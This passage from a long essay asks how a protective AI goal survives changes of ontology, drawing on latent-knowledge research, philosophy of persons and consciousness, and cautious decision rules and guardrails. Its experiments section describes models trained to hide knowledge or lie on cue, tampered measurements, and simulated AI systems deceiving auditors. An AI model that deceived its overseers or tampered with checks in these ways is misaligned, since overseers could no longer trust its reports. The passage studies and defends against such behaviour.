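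The reply doesn't prove that such a method is impossible, and its authors say they found no formal contradiction. Readers raised several objections:

- A method can improve forever without getting far. A program that classifies essays could learn to ignore one blank space at the end, then two, then three, and never learn anything else.
- No realistic guarantee is perfect. If each round were 99% reliable, and the errors were independent, a hundred rounds would all succeed only 37% of the time.
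- Narrow elicitation doesn't require an answer to every case. The reporter can say that a case is unclear, and the system can choose plans that avoid it.

The last objection is the most important for a protective goal. According to the reply, knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values, as the example of the dog shows. The causal history test helps a little, since the dog didn't acquire its body in the normal way, but neither did a dog with a transplanted kidney. Somebody still has to say which departures from the normal history matter, so ordinary facts reduce how much a system must know about values without removing the need for that knowledge.

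### Experiments on tampering and hidden knowledge

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), one of the early experiments, represents the vault in short computer programs. The vault is a list containing a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run code that can change the list. Three measurements then check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while altered functions report the right shine and word.

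The training data included 5,000 programs in which the measurements were always right and 20,000 in which they could be wrong. A tenth of the 20,000 were unlabelled fakes that passed all three checks. Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. One of their methods trains a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's internal states, to recognise what programs with disagreeing measurements have in common. Disagreement between the measurements means that something like tampering has occurred.

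On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues also wrote stories about AI systems that had to earn a certain profit, and some of these systems deceived the auditors instead. The probe for tampering did best on these stories, but still did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers. No method closed much of the gap when the task was to recognise faulty code that passed its tests.

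Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob", for example, the models learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes on the Alice questions and tested them on the Bob questions. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between untruthful and truthful contexts, so the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

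The probe recovered 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. By the measure Mallen and colleagues used, this means it ranked a true statement above a false one a little under 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also built an anomaly detector, which learns what a model's internal states normally look like and flags unusual ones. It scored 0.95 out of 1 at separating Bob's questions from Alice's.

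That score did not generalize. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many kinds of detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

More recent experiments look for facts that a model uses but doesn't disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's sex. They also trained two other families of models with secrets. Another AI system then tried to guess each secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue.

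Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that nobody had trained specially for the experiment. Qwen3 models, from China, often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions and compared the answers with over 1,500 established facts. Models answered more truthfully after further training on honesty in unrelated subjects, when the prompt contained examples of truthful answers, or when they continued a plain text instead of replying in the usual conversation format. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers. However, a censored model could judge whether its own answers were false almost as well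 as an uncensored model could.

Such results are hard to interpret, as the technique of continuing a text shows. It worked well when the text ended by introducing an answer from an "Unbiased AI". The model may have been drawing on its own information, or it may have been predicting what a well-informed speaker would say. Both processes would give the same answer about the Tiananmen protests, because well-informed people know the truth. But the second process is a kind of human simulator, and it would fail on a trick that no human understands.

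Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to get honest answers from a model trained on flawed feedback by describing the flaws to it. They trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct. The rewards often favoured agreeing with the user, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, which had never been the case in training. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, versus 47.9% for models trained without these descriptions. Three of the nine runs failed to improve. In a second experiment, on slanted political articles, the method raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before it saw any slanted articles.

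These experiments are good evidence that models can contain true information that their answers don't reveal, and that people can often extract some of it. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the ontology changes, because the hidden facts concerned sums, sexes and historical events, all of which the researchers could state in their own words and check. Nobody has tested the case that matters most for a protective goal, in which a predictor has learned concepts that people lack and the fact to extract is whether anyone is still alive.

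### What ordinary facts leave out

A definition of existential catastrophe based on ordinary facts about human lives can cover extinction, provided that people only need to be able to understand and predict those facts in advance. "In 2300 no one is alive" is a clear statement today, even though nobody would be there to confirm it. A definition based on what people notice would miss extinction, the clearest case of existential catastrophe, because nobody experiences it. On the related question of evidence for a catastrophe, Greaves points out that if humanity dies out, the person evaluating the event doesn't become more pessimistic, because that person no longer exists.

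People can also live through a catastrophe without noticing it. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. The ordinary facts about people's lives, including their lack of freedom, would be the same under a regime that was about to collapse. A truthful reporter might help, since people understand the question "Can anyone still overthrow this government?", but the human simulator would answer that there was hope.

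Greaves considers a definition that would handle this case by using objective chances, which are probabilities that belong to the situation itself and don't depend on anyone's evidence. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between two times if the expected value of the future, calculated from the chances at each time, falls by a large enough fraction. The takeover counts because it lowers the chance of a good future whether or not anyone finds out, while the later discovery that the regime is permanent doesn't change that chance and so doesn't count.

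Greaves takes these chances from ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, which she calls macrotheoretical. The chances of microscopic physics wouldn't work because, if physics is deterministic, the chance of the actual future is always 1, and nothing that happens could lower the expected value. In a large-scale description, a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if the motion of its atoms determines the result. President Kennedy was speaking of chance in the same way when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

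Someone then has to choose the level of description, since chemistry, biology, psychology and social science are all large-scale compared with microscopic physics. Suppose a regime takes power that depends entirely on one leader, who has a tumour that no doctor has found. The regime might have a 5% chance of falling on a political description and a 60% chance on a medical one. If the future is worth 100 when the regime falls and nothing when it doesn't, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future by 95 on the first description and by 40 on the second. If an existential catastrophe requires a loss of at least 90, the takeover is one on the political description but not on the medical one. Greaves thinks that one level might be privileged, or that the concept might be relative to a level. She prefers probabilities based on evidence, because levels make the definition unhelpfully complicated.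 A definition based on ordinary facts about human lives raises the same difficulty, since calling facts "ordinary" already selects a level.

They also leave out successors that aren't human. If people gradually and willingly turned themselves into a wiser kind of being, it would be unclear for a time whether humans were still alive, and under the narrow approach this would count as a sign that something had gone wrong. Greaves would not necessarily count the change as a catastrophe. Christiano and colleagues could reply that the approach only postpones such changes until people have thought about them. But an instruction that mentions only humans gives a system no reason to notice if millions of digital minds are suffering, and a postponement could be very harmful to them.

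California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that has been in force since January 2026, shows how a definition can work in ordinary terms such as casualties, which inspectors can count without knowing what matter is ultimately made of. To pose a catastrophic risk under the law, a model must threaten to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

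The thresholds are far below the level of an existential catastrophe, so any sudden disaster that killed everyone would exceed them almost immediately. They would be less useful for identifying a slow or bloodless catastrophe. A regime could take permanent control of the world without injuring 50 people in any single incident or destroying any buildings.

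## What if the new theory revises persons or experience?

A law that counts casualties, as SB 53 does, needs no theory of matter, but it assumes that each living body is one person, that a person either survives an event or doesn't, and that injuries involve real suffering. Philosophers have serious arguments against each of these assumptions. If any of those arguments succeeds, a goal of protecting people, stated in ordinary terms, may need to be translated into the terms of the new theory, just as a goal about diamonds does.

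### Personites

Four-dimensionalists think that people have parts in time, so your childhood is as real a part of you as the last ten miles are of a road. One attraction of this view is that relativity treats time much like a dimension of space. On the rival view, the whole person is present at every moment, and "you-yesterday" is only "a stilted way of talking about you", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts*.

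If every stretch of a road is an object, every stretch of a life should be one too. In *Ethics and the Generous Ontology* (2010), Eric Olson examines the view that for every period of a person's life, there is a being just like that person that exists only during that period. Olson calls these beings subpeople. Mark Johnston, who wrote two papers about them in 2016 and 2017, calls them personites. On this view, one of your personites began this morning and will end tonight, and until then it shares your body and apparently your thoughts.

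This becomes a moral problem when anyone makes a sacrifice for a later benefit. *The personite problem remains* (Noonan 2025) retells Johnston's example of someone who endures the drudgery of learning Hungarian before a holiday in Hungary that makes up for it. But one of the learner's personites goes through the drudgery and ceases to exist before the trip. If that personite matters morally, the learner has made it suffer for nothing. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* adds that a child who calls homework unfair is arguably right, and that putting a fat dog on a diet wrongs the dog's short-lived counterparts. In *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites*, even a rescue is suspect, because when a bystander shoves a man out of the path of a car, some of the personites that suffer the fall don't last long enough to benefit.

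Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that personites do matter. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Every person has moral status.
2. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, whatever surrounds them, either both have moral status or neither does.
3. Every personite is exactly like some possible person.
4. So every personite has moral status.

To see why the third premise is plausible, suppose a woman comes into existence fully formed this morning, lives a day that matches yours in every detail, and dies suddenly tonight. She would be a person, and your personite for today would differ from her only in what came before and after it.

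An AI system that accepted the conclusion and counted personites as separate beings would have bizarre priorities. A life of 80 years contains 29,220 days and about 427 million stretches of one or more whole days, each of which would count as a personite. A headache halfway through that life would fall on about 213 million of them, but a headache on the day of birth would fall on only 29,220. The system would give the midlife headache about 7,300 times as much weight as the one at birth.

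One way to avoid this is to treat suffering like mass. A bronze statue and the bronze it consists of don't weigh twice as much together as either does alone, and a headache that you share with your personites might likewise count only once. That restores the total but doesn't compensate the personite that learned Hungarian. Johnston mentions the idea as perhaps the only refuge for a believer in personites. In the abstract of his *2018 Gareth Evans Memorial Lecture*, he concludes that if scientific naturalism is true, all of ethics is "bunk" except hedonistic utilitarianism and similar views. (Naturalism here is the view that a completed natural science could account for everything in space and time.)

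Kaiserman's reply uses stage theory, according to which a person is a single momentary stage. According to the more familiar worm theory, a person is the whole series of stages from birth to death. For a stage theorist, "I will be in France" is true of a stage because a later stage, related to it in the right way (perhaps by continuity of mind or body), is in France. On this view, personites are extended in time but no possible person is, so no personite is exactly like a possible person, and the third premise is false. A long series of stages then deserves no more concern in its own right than the object made up of Kaiserman and Mick Jagger.

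Worm theorists and stage theorists agree about which things exist but disagree about which of them the word "person" names, and no observation could settle that disagreement. An AI system could therefore know everything that exists and still not know whether learning Hungarian was harmless. Kaiserman rejects worm theory because it conflicts with basic ethical principles. This way of arguing seems reasonable, but an AI system could use it only if it counted ordinary moral judgements as evidence about what its words mean.

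The stage-theoretic reply may not be enough. Noonan (2022), in *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, argues that Johnston's argument can be reworked to threaten stage theory just as much. Montminy and Russo (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, try to help both theories by asking what suffering and compensation primarily belong to. The stages that studied Hungarian wanted a good holiday, and later stages with the same memories and character have one. The personite's end therefore doesn't frustrate its wishes and is nothing to grieve over. Noonan objects that this depends on the personite having the relevant wishes. He imagines making his seven-year-old daughter do her homework. It is hard to believe that a personite that ends on her eighth birthday gets what it wanted when she finds a good job at 21.

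Denying that personites exist is simpler. Johnston thinks a naturalist can't do this, because another community could use "person" for something with stricter conditions of survival and would be making no mistake. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* replies with the example of the Grote Professor of Mind and Logic in London. A community could say, correctly in its own language, that the Grote Professor was Canadian from 1988 to 1998 and did not exist between 1982 and 1988. It wouldn't follow that there is an extra thinking being besides the people who held the post, since the phrase could just refer to a list of people and dates. A new vocabulary doesn't by itself bring new beings into existence, and an AI system that invents concepts quickly should not assume that it does.

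The dispute over personites doesn't affect whether extinction has occurred. Every personite is a stretch of some person's life, so if no person is alive in 2300, no personite is either. The dispute does matter for definitions that measure the value of the future by what happens to individuals, especially those that depend on whether the individual who bears a burden also gets the benefit.

### Parfit and the end of a person

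Derek Parfit questioned whether a person's survival is what we should care about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he supposes that either half of someone's brain could sustain her memories and character alone. If surgeons move one half into a new body and the other half dies, she survives. If they move the halves into two bodies, two people wake up who remember her life. She can't be identical to both, since they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to identify her with one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, she no longer exists. Yet her relation to each of them is exactly what it would have been if the other half had died. Parfit concludes that the double transplant must also preserve what matters, which is psychological connection with someone in the future, whether or not that person is her.

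If "death" means that a person ceases to exist, the operation kills her, and an AI system that minimises deaths would try to prevent it. If everyone on Earth chose to divide, the system would count more than eight billion deaths, even though the population had doubled. On Parfit's view, those people would have lost little or nothing of what gives them reason to fear death. A protective goal based on his view would be to prevent these psychological connections from ending, so it would allow the operation.

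His view also makes death partly a matter of degree. Parfit (1973) distinguishes connectedness (direct links such as memories and intentions) from continuity (overlapping chains of those links). If a person keeps 99.99% of these links from each day to the next, continuity holds over a lifetime because no day breaks the chain. But after 60 years only about 11% of the original links remain (0.9999 to the power of 21,900).

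An AI system could go wrong with either relation. If it tried to preserve connectedness, it would count growing up as a slow death and might try to stop people from changing. If it tried to preserve continuity, it could gradually replace everybody's memories and values over a few decades without recording any loss. People distinguish growing up from brainwashing by asking how a change came about and whether the person would accept it, and neither relation includes these considerations.

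Even without division, a person and their body can die at different times. In a 2019 interview with The ORB, *From Lindrum's to Princeton, and Surfaces to the Hereafter*, Johnston imagines a human body destroyed except for the cerebrum, which somebody keeps alive. He thinks the cerebrum could go on supporting reflective thought for a short time, so that a diminished person would remain although no human body did. In that case, a count of human bodies would leave out a person who still existed.

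Division also complicates the value function V in Greaves's formula, because we have to decide whether dividing adds a person. According to person-affecting views, we have no duty to create extra people, other things being equal. On these views, extinction tends to be less bad, since much of what it prevents is the existence of future people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) uses cases like Parfit's to argue that such views either lose their apparent advantages and face problems like those of their rivals, or are less person-affecting than they seemed.

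### If nothing feels the way it seems to

Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like, for example the hurtfulness of a toothache. It seems to be private, impossible to describe to someone who has never felt it, and known directly by the person having it. Illusionists, such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett, deny that anything has this combination of properties. On their account, when you have a toothache, nerves signal damage, you want it to stop, and you can't think about much else. Your brain also monitors these processes and misrepresents them to you as an inner quality with those properties. Illusionists compare this to a conjuring trick, where something does happen on stage, but not what the audience thinks it sees.

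Most people believe that torture is bad at least partly because of how it feels. In *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer argues that this belief raises a problem for illusionists, who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. If they agree that this badness depends on phenomenal consciousness, they may have to accept that torture is less bad than we thought, or bad only for other reasons. If they disagree, they need to argue against a very widespread intuition.

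Kammerer's *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) extends the worry to materialists who aren't illusionists. People believe that feelings have a special value, and they believe it because of how feelings seem in introspection. But feelings also seem in introspection to be utterly unlike anything physical, and materialists think this appearance is false. They therefore have less reason to trust introspection about value.

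Suppose an AI system has a written objective whose V adds up felt pleasure and subtracts felt pain, with "felt" defined in terms of phenomenal consciousness. If the system becomes certain of illusionism, every possible world has a value of zero under V. Both sides of Greaves's strict inequality are then zero, so the inequality never holds and no event, including extinction, counts as an existential catastrophe. The system would be indifferent to a plague, as would an agent that valued only people made of indivisible atoms.

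Illusionists reply that they reject a theory about suffering but still accept that suffering exists. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett says that to suffer is to have one's hopes, plans and projects thwarted, and that no indescribable awful state is needed. This account fits a refugee's suffering quite well but has trouble with a newborn's, because a newborn has no projects.

A more general reply starts from Frankish's idea that introspection mistakes some physical property of a toothache for a felt quality. He calls such properties quasi-phenomenal. Illusionists can say that pain is bad because of this property, or because of the distress and aversion that go with it. Accepting illusionism would then make little practical difference for human beings. The same people would be in pain on the same occasions, so a system that had ranked outcomes by how much felt pain they contained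 could keep its ranking.

The choice of replacement matters a great deal for other creatures. A lobster may react to damage and try to escape it without representing its own states as anything special. A future AI system might describe its states as indescribable feelings, and really represent them that way, without having anything like a body to damage. We have more reason to be concerned for the lobster if distress makes pain bad, and for the AI system if the misrepresentation does. Someone who believes in phenomenal consciousness can say there is a fact about which of them feels pain, even if nobody can discover it, but for an illusionist, part of the question seems to be what we decide to care about.

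Any definition of existential catastrophe that rests on experience has a considerable weakness. Most of the minds in a long future might not be human, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether a future full of such minds would be wonderful or worthless. The definition would probably still protect humans under every serious theory, provided it wasn't tied to one of them.

### Do values survive the discovery?

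The AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked which human values are stable under changes of ontology, and he suspects that many aren't. He begins with people who dislike betting. Decision theory treats every action with an uncertain result as a bet, including getting out of bed. Someone who adopts this view may find it hard to keep disapproving of bets, since bets are no longer a separate class of actions to avoid.

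Ngo thinks our other values may be equally fragile because of where they came from. Evolution gave us drives that were rough proxies for reproducing, and we learned rough rules for satisfying those drives. People can come to value such rules for their own sake, but the concepts in them are messy and tend not to hold up as understanding improves. He suggests that happiness may be one such concept. If it is tied to the signal by which a brain learns that things are going better than it predicted, then producing it deliberately would interfere with learning. He thinks the concept might make little sense to someone who fully understood minds, rather as some Buddhists regard happiness as an illusion. He isn't arguing that future agents should give up happiness to be more effective.

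Some readers objected to the example itself. "Betting" in the everyday sense means taking large risks for large rewards, and buying groceries isn't that. Decision theory has a broader concept with the same name, but the everyday concept still picks out a real difference, and a person can go on caring about it. This objection seems right, and it applies to new theories in general, because a theory can omit a distinction without showing that the distinction is unreal.

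Other critics hold that real values always survive changes of ontology. When people learned that human beings consist of atoms and have no immortal souls, they redefined what they valued and went on valuing each other. Similarly, a child who comes home to find that his mother was too busy to bake the cake he expected doesn't change his values. He learns that the world contains less of what he wants, and he can bake a cake himself. If somebody does drop a value after a discovery, these critics say, it was only a means to something else or a stand-in for something that does exist. One of them suggested that we might define values as whatever is robust to changes of ontology.

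That definition would make the claim true, but it wouldn't help engineers who write "happiness" into a protective goal. They need to know in advance whether the goal will still work after a discovery, not be told that if it fails, happiness was never a real value. The cake example is also a poor guide to the hardest cases. For many believers, God is what makes other things good, so losing God is not like losing one good thing among many. And a robot that valued only felt pleasure would have nothing to redefine if it learned that nobody in its universe had ever felt any. The critic who defended the cake example accepted this, and said that the universe would simply be worthless to such a robot. That accurately describes the robot's values, but it is also a very good reason not to build such a robot.

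A believer who expects to lose her faith may also deny that the person who comes after speaks for her. One participant in the discussion argued that the body and the name continue, but that one agent has died and another has taken over. If so, a value can appear to survive a change of theory only because people still use the same word for it. Modern secular people can truly say "We still value humans", but a medieval Christian might say that they value something else under the same name.

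The critic who seems to me most useful for a protective goal argues about which models to use, not about what is real. He says happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is a legitimate part of good models of human beings at a certain level of detail. If future decision-makers conclude that happiness doesn't exist, they have chosen models that leave it out. He doesn't want anyone to model him that way, and he regards this as one of his preferences about which preferences count as his. That preference isn't unscientific. An engineer can predict traffic by treating cars as a fluid, but still needs a model with people in it to decide whether a road is safe.

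An AI system could respect such preferences by keeping a separate everyday model for values, as Wei Dai thinks humans do. This lets people influence which concepts the system uses to evaluate their lives, but it gives no guidance about beings who lack such preferences or can't express them.

### Is there still a table?

Many of these worries rest on the thought that science shows familiar things to be unreal. In his Gifford Lectures of 1927, the physicist Arthur Eddington said he was sitting at two tables. One was solid and coloured. The other, the table of physics, was nearly all empty space, and he held that only that one was really there. Johnston calls this nonsense in his interview with The ORB. He says there was one table in the room, and physicists had discovered that it had a very surprising constitution.

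David Chalmers has given the most systematic defence of this kind of answer, in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022). He argues that tables would exist even if we had always lived in a computer simulation, though most people would say that there would then be only the appearance of tables. His argument rests on structuralism about the physical world. Physics tells us only how an electron interacts with other things and how it affects what we observe. If computational processes interact in those ways, then they are electrons, and tables consist of them. Learning that we live in a simulation would be like learning that matter consists of quantum fields. Both would tell us what tables are made of, which presupposes that tables exist.

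The argument resembles Lewis's way of defining a term by its role, and it works well for a protective goal. People eat, talk, remember and look after their children whether they consist of particles, fields or bits. A system that understood this would not conclude that there was no humanity to protect because a new theory didn't include persons among its basic entities. It also would not mistake a video of people for people, since the images on a screen don't interact with one another as people do.

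Structuralism implies that a word survives a change of theory if something in the world is organised in the way the word requires. The argument rightly doesn't extend to the medieval benefactor's souls, because they were supposed to outlive the body and face possible damnation, and on the new theory nothing has that structure.

Personites cause the opposite difficulty, because too many things may have the structure of a person. The case of the woman who divides causes it too, since two later people are related to her as a person is normally related to her future self. Structuralism implies that persons exist, but we can't use it to determine how many of the candidates to count, or which of them no longer exist after a death.

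Structuralism helps least with experience. Chalmers himself thinks that phenomenal consciousness, such as what a toothache feels like, exists over and above structure. If he is right, a perfect copy of the structure of human life could in principle lack the experience that made that life worth protecting. Illusionists think that a toothache is nothing more than structure, so they can adapt his argument about tables to defend the reality of pain. Structuralism therefore protects "suffering" from revision only if illusionists, or others who identify suffering with its role, are right about what suffering is.

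Chalmers's argument is also limited, for tables as much as for people, to discoveries about what things have been made of all along. He doesn't think that a virtual kitten is a biological one. If people turn out to have been digital from the start, then digital people are what we have always meant by "people". But uploading all of humanity would change what people are made of, and an agent could accept Chalmers's argument about tables without knowing whether to allow that.

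## Must an action be acceptable under every candidate ontology?

An agent that can't tell whether people would survive uploading could restrict itself to plans that are acceptable whichever view of uploading is true. The unanimity rule generalises this by allowing an action only if it is acceptable under every candidate ontology, meaning every ontology that the agent thinks may be true.

To apply the rule, the agent translates its protective goal into each candidate ontology and estimates how much an action would cost on each. Let L(a, o) be the expected loss from action a if ontology o is true, as a percentage of what the future would be worth on o if nothing went wrong. If the limit is ℓ, the rule is

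allow a if and only if L(a, o) ≤ ℓ for every candidate ontology o

The agent doesn't need to know how probable each ontology is. It also doesn't need to compare the value of a life across ontologies, because each loss is a fraction of the future's value on the same ontology.

### An example

Imagine a plague with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Governments could do nothing, build shelters, or upload everyone with a scanner that destroys the brain. An AI system with a protective goal takes three views of uploading seriously. On the first, uploaded people survive. On the second, they die but conscious copies replace them. On the third, the copies feel nothing, however much they talk and behave like people. The expected losses, which are invented, are:

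| Action | Uploaded people survive | Conscious copies replace them | The copies feel nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload everyone | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build shelters | 4 | 4 | 4 |

On the second view, the loss from uploading is only 5 because most of the future's value lies in later generations, which conscious copies could still bring about. On the third view, uploading leaves nobody for whom anything could go well.

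With a limit of 5, only the shelters pass. Uploading fails only under the third view, and doing nothing fails under all three. The main attraction of the rule is that the system can recommend shelters without resolving questions about personal identity or consciousness. If shelters are impossible, though, nothing passes. The limit matters as much as the list of views, since a limit of 10 would let the governments do nothing and a limit of 3 would rule out even the shelters.

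### Maxmin and the status quo

Economists have developed similar rules for people who can't assign probabilities with confidence. In a standard example from Daniel Ellsberg, two urns each hold 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black, and the second has red and black in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thought it was below one half should prefer the second urn when black wins.

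In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that such people could be using a whole set of probability assignments, C, and judging each option by the worst of them. If u is the value of an outcome and E_p is the average under the assignment p, then they consider option f at least as good as option g if

min over p in C of E_p[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of E_p[u(g)]

The maxmin rule picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. Under this rule, a $100 bet on red is worth $50 with the first urn, but nothing with the second if C allows for the possibility that the second urn has no red balls.

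In the plague example, the uncertainty is about which view of uploading is true. If C includes every way of dividing probability among the three views, the worst assignment for uploading gives the third view probability 1. Maxmin therefore compares only the largest loss in each row of the table: 100 for uploading, 10 for doing nothing and 4 for shelters. It selects shelters or, if they are impossible, doing nothing. Maxmin always selects an option, however bad, but the unanimity rule can reject them all because it compares the same three losses with a maximum acceptable loss.

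Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options, and proposes that they accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. In his *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (2011), this means that the change must raise the expected payoff under all the probability distributions being considered. If doing nothing is the status quo, then under this rule governments should switch to shelters, which lose less on every view, but not to uploading.

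Staying put by default prevents a series of switches that leaves a government worse off on every view. Uploading is better than the shelters on the first view and worse on the other two, so neither ranks above the other. The same is true of uploading and some leaky shelters that would lose 4.5 on every view. A government that was willing to switch between options it couldn't rank might abandon good shelters for uploading, then abandon uploading for the leaky shelters, which are worse than the good ones on every view. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a paper on the Reserve Bank of Australia's website, explains that Bewley introduced his assumption of inertia to prevent such inconsistent series of decisions.

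The drawback of Bewley's rule is that its answer depends on the status quo. If an uploading programme were already under way and counted as the status quo, the rule would keep it going, because the shelters are worse on the first view, whereas the unanimity rule would stop it.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) connects maxmin with Bewley's way of comparing options. It calls a choice objectively rational if you can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince you that it is wrong. Under the paper's axioms, Bewley's comparison describes the objective kind and maxmin the subjective kind, with the same set C. The two are linked by a principle of caution, under which you take an option with a certain outcome unless you have a compelling reason to prefer the uncertain one. Shelters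 and doing nothing count as certain because each loses the same amount on every view. Nobody can prove that uploading is better than doing nothing, so a cautious agent without shelters does nothing. Gilboa and colleagues grant that this principle is very demanding, and that critics have often called worst-case reasoning unreasonable.

### Cautious guardrails and pessimistic agents

Some AI researchers have proposed guardrails that work in much the same way. A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. That member may be outvoted if the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, but the committee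 can't underestimate the true risk if it always follows whoever predicts the most harm.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail consults only those that are plausible enough. It ranks them by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of harm never exceeds the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. This holds as long as

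α < δ × (the initial probability of the true theory)

If the true theory started with a probability of 1%, and you want to be 95% sure that the bound holds, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The guardrail must then take into account any theory with at least 0.05% of the total probability.

The three views of uploading predict the same observations, since the copies would behave alike under all of them, so no evidence could change their relative probabilities. The bound still holds because it doesn't require theories to make different predictions. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when somebody records it. While the recording works properly, the data can't distinguish between them, but a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can try to avoid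 even a single act of tampering.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent plays for up to 25 turns and learns from each payout how the levers work. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the risk over all the theories. They list the guardrail's overcaution as an open problem.

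The experiment also shows how small risks accumulate. If each turn carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the risk over 25 turns is about 93%. Losses to humanity's future can accumulate in the same way, even if each action stays within a set limit. Fourteen actions that each lose 5% of the remaining future would leave less than half of the original. A system should therefore apply the unanimity rule to whole plans.

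In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) had earlier designed a theoretical agent that is cautious without a separate guardrail. It considers only its most probable models of the world, taking enough of them to cover a share β of its belief, say 95%, and follows the policy that would earn the most reward in the worst of these models. It therefore applies maxmin to a limited set. The agent hands a decision to a mentor, who may be a human, whenever every policy is worthless in the worst case, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that it asks for help less and less often.

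Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits of time and memory, the probability that the agent never takes the step that first causes E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model of the world. The factor c compares w with the agent's initial belief in a second model, which is identical to the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Since E hasn't happened yet, the two models fit the evidence equally well, and their relative probability hasn't changed. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the second model in the set, and so expects no reward after E. Nobody has ever uploaded all of humanity, so such an agent would probably leave that step to its mentor, even if its designers had never thought of uploading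 and had no theory about what it does to people.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1% and c is one tenth, a β of 99.99% guarantees a probability of at least 90%, but a β of 95% guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a long period first. They acknowledge that the calculations are tractable only for very simple sets of models.

More recent work has moved away from the worst case. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates probabilities and, they argue, acquires no goals of its own. Its guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would increase the log-odds of a harmful event compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). An increase from 1% to 2% raises them by 0.70, and one from one in a million to two in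 a million by 0.69. Doubling a small risk therefore counts about the same however small the risk was, which is useful if the event is an improbable catastrophe. They set a separate limit on the risk from the whole period of use, since the risks of single answers could add up.

This guardrail averages over theories, so one theory that predicts harm raises the estimated risk but does not automatically block the answer. The predictor also considers several readings of the word "harm", and the guardrail is more likely to withhold an answer that is dangerous under one of them. People still have to choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio and colleagues think that choosing one that holds up under optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem.

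### Where the candidates come from

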